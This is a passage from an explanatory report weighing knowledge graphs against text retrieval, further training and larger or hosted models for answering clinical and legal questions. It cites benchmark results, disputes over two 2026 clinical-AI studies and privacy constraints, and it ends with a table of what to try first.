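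But the graph search had information that the text search lacked. Kore and Krishnan added the report's name to each graph entry before computing its embedding, giving entries such as "Gross Margin Percentage - 2023 Q3 AAPL". They put the report's name at the top of each text passage too, but left it out of the passage's embedding. So the graph search could match the company and quarter in a question, while the text search often had to choose among near-identical passages from different quarters. Adding the name to the passage embeddings might have produced much of the gain without a graph. A hospital with several editions of a guideline, or a law office with several versions of a statute, should try this before building a graph.

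Graphs also have an advantage on questions about a whole collection, such as which complaints recur in a year's letters from patients, because text retrieval finds only a few passages. According to *When Is Graph Structure Worth Its Cost?* (2026), GraphRAG instead groups related entries and has a language model summarise each group in advance, so the system can answer from the summaries.

The evidence that these answers are better is weak. *TRIAGE* (2026) notes that most evaluations of such systems have a language model pick the better answer from each pair. Language models are unreliable graders, as with GPT-4o on the Polish legal judgments.

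Text retrieval also takes less computation to set up. A text index needs only an embedding for each passage, and a small embedding model can be enough. Wedge and colleagues used one with 0.6 billion parameters that scored 70.75 on a standard retrieval test, almost the same as the 70.88 of a model with 8 billion. Most fact graphs also need a language model to read every passage and extract triples, although some newer systems, such as LazyGraphRAG, build the graph without one. Graph systems also differ in how many tokens they use to prepare the documents. HippoRAG 2 used about 1.5 to 2.75 times as many as the method proposed in *UnWeaving the knots of GraphRAG*.

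### Further training

Training can teach a model to use a graph's knowledge without triples in the prompt. In one approach, software converts each graph entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the entry's connections, so two drugs for the same disease get similar numbers. A small separate network then learns to translate these numbers into the form the language model uses for words. MEG, an early example from 2024, does this with UMLS. For the warfarin question, such a model would receive the question's text and a translated embedding for each drug. This keeps the prompt short, but a pharmacist can't read the embeddings to check which fact led to the answer.

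The other approach uses a graph to write training examples. Software takes a question with a known answer and looks for paths in the graph that connect the two. A large model turns each path into a step-by-step explanation, and the small model trains on thousands of these. The small model can then answer without the graph. The training questions must not overlap with the test questions, because this method uses the correct answers.

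Training with graphs has so far produced modest gains. In the studies by Seo and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues, Llama-3-8B scored at most 66.9% on MedQA after such training. Qwen 3.5 9B scores 91.9% without it, so replacing the old model would have raised the score far more than training it did.

Medical training may also help more with exams than with open questions. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options, the two MedGemma models lost 40.0 and 37.6 points, more than any of the other ten models. The researchers suggest that medically trained models rely more on the options. On MedBullets alone, though, the smaller MedGemma lost about as much as the average model.

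Further training is a poor way to store facts that change, such as dose limits, because each change may require more training and testing. It makes more sense for skills that stay the same, such as writing in a required format or recognising when to ask about consent.

### A larger or hosted model

With a larger open model, the data stays on the institution's own hardware. MedGemma 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B should both fit on a 24-gigabyte graphics card after 4-bit compression. They score almost the same as Qwen 3.5 9B on MedQA, 3 to 6 points higher on MedMCQA and 4 to 5 points higher on MedBullets, though the margin of error on MedBullets is about as large as the gain. Qwen 3.5 35B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it can run quickly despite its size.

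Combining several small models is less promising. Nananukul and Kejriwal had the smaller model from each of six developers vote on every answer. The vote was right 85.1% of the time, but the best of the six scored 86.8% on its own.

The strongest models run on their developers' computers. In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study by Vishwanath and colleagues that compared three of them with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two clinical tools that retrieve medical literature. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores on 500 MedQA questions and 500 items from HealthBench, which grades free-text answers against criteria written by physicians.

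| System | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 |

The general models also did better on 100 real questions from physicians. Twelve clinicians graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. The clinical tools did about as well as Google's AI search summaries.

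MedQA is no longer much use for choosing between such systems. Qwen 3.5 9B, which fits on a home computer's graphics card, scored 91.9% on the full test, at least matching both clinical tools. On HealthBench, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru could reproduce a score near 88 only on an easier part called Consensus, where GPT-5.2 scored 90.9 and the benchmark's own ideal answers scored about 82. On the full version, GPT-5.2 and the ideal answers both scored about 47. A score of 88 therefore doesn't mean that 88% of the medical advice was right.

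The makers of both tools objected to the study. According to Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, OpenEvidence alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest and demanded a retraction. It also complained that the general models had probably seen the benchmark questions in training, a problem peer reviewers had also raised. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, said the team stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests.

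A later study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite. In it, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions in their own specialties. For accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's win rate was 21 points lower than its loss rate.

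This study may also be biased, because the questions came from OpenEvidence's users, the company ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed it. OpenEvidence also led on a separate set of HealthBench questions, though by a smaller margin of 14 points.

Neither study isolates the effect of retrieval. The companies behind the clinical tools haven't published which models they use, and Feng and colleagues gave all the general models web search. The results can help a hospital decide which products to try, but they don't show whether adding a graph to its own model would help.

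Price is seldom the main obstacle to using a hosted model. Nananukul and Kejriwal paid $3.29 per thousand correct exam answers from GPT-5.6 Luna. Privacy is more likely to rule out a hosted model, but Spichak reports that many hospitals are introducing assistants based on general models that vendors advertise as HIPAA-compliant. HIPAA allows a hospital to share patient data with a company that signs a contract to protect it. The GDPR also allows this under contract, but restricts transfers outside the EU.

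Staff can't use a hosted model if the provider won't sign a suitable contract, if a court has sealed the file, or if local law or a client's instructions require the data to stay on the premises. They may still be able to use one for general questions that reveal nothing about a patient or client, such as whether fluconazole interacts with warfarin.

### What to try first

Each test in the table should use the institution's own questions and count broken answers and severe errors separately. The graph should be added to the best version of the simpler option, because beating an old unaided model proves little.

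| Situation | First thing to try | Test that would justify adding a graph |
|---|---|---|
| The current model is more than a year old | The best new model that fits the same hardware | The new model still lacks facts when asked about them directly, and the graph contains them |
| The answer is usually in one passage of a handbook or statute | Text retrieval, with the document's name and date in each passage's embedding | Adding the graph fixes more answers than it breaks, without adding severe errors |
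| The answer is spread over several documents | Text retrieval that also follows headings and cross-references | Extracted triples raise accuracy on answered questions as well as the number answered |
| Staff want themes from a whole collection | A summary of each document, then a summary of those | Experts who don't know which system wrote each answer prefer the graph's answers |
| The question is a fixed lookup, such as a drug interaction or filing deadline | An existing checker, or a tested query on an ordinary table | The lookup needs chains of facts that the existing tool misses |
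| The facts are private or very recent | The relevant record or document in the prompt | The model misses links between records even when text retrieval finds them |
| The model has the facts but applies them badly | A stronger model, or further training | Supplying the right triples by hand corrects the answers |
| The rules allow an outside provider | A hosted model under a suitable contract | The hosted model still misses local facts after text retrieval, and the graph supplies them |
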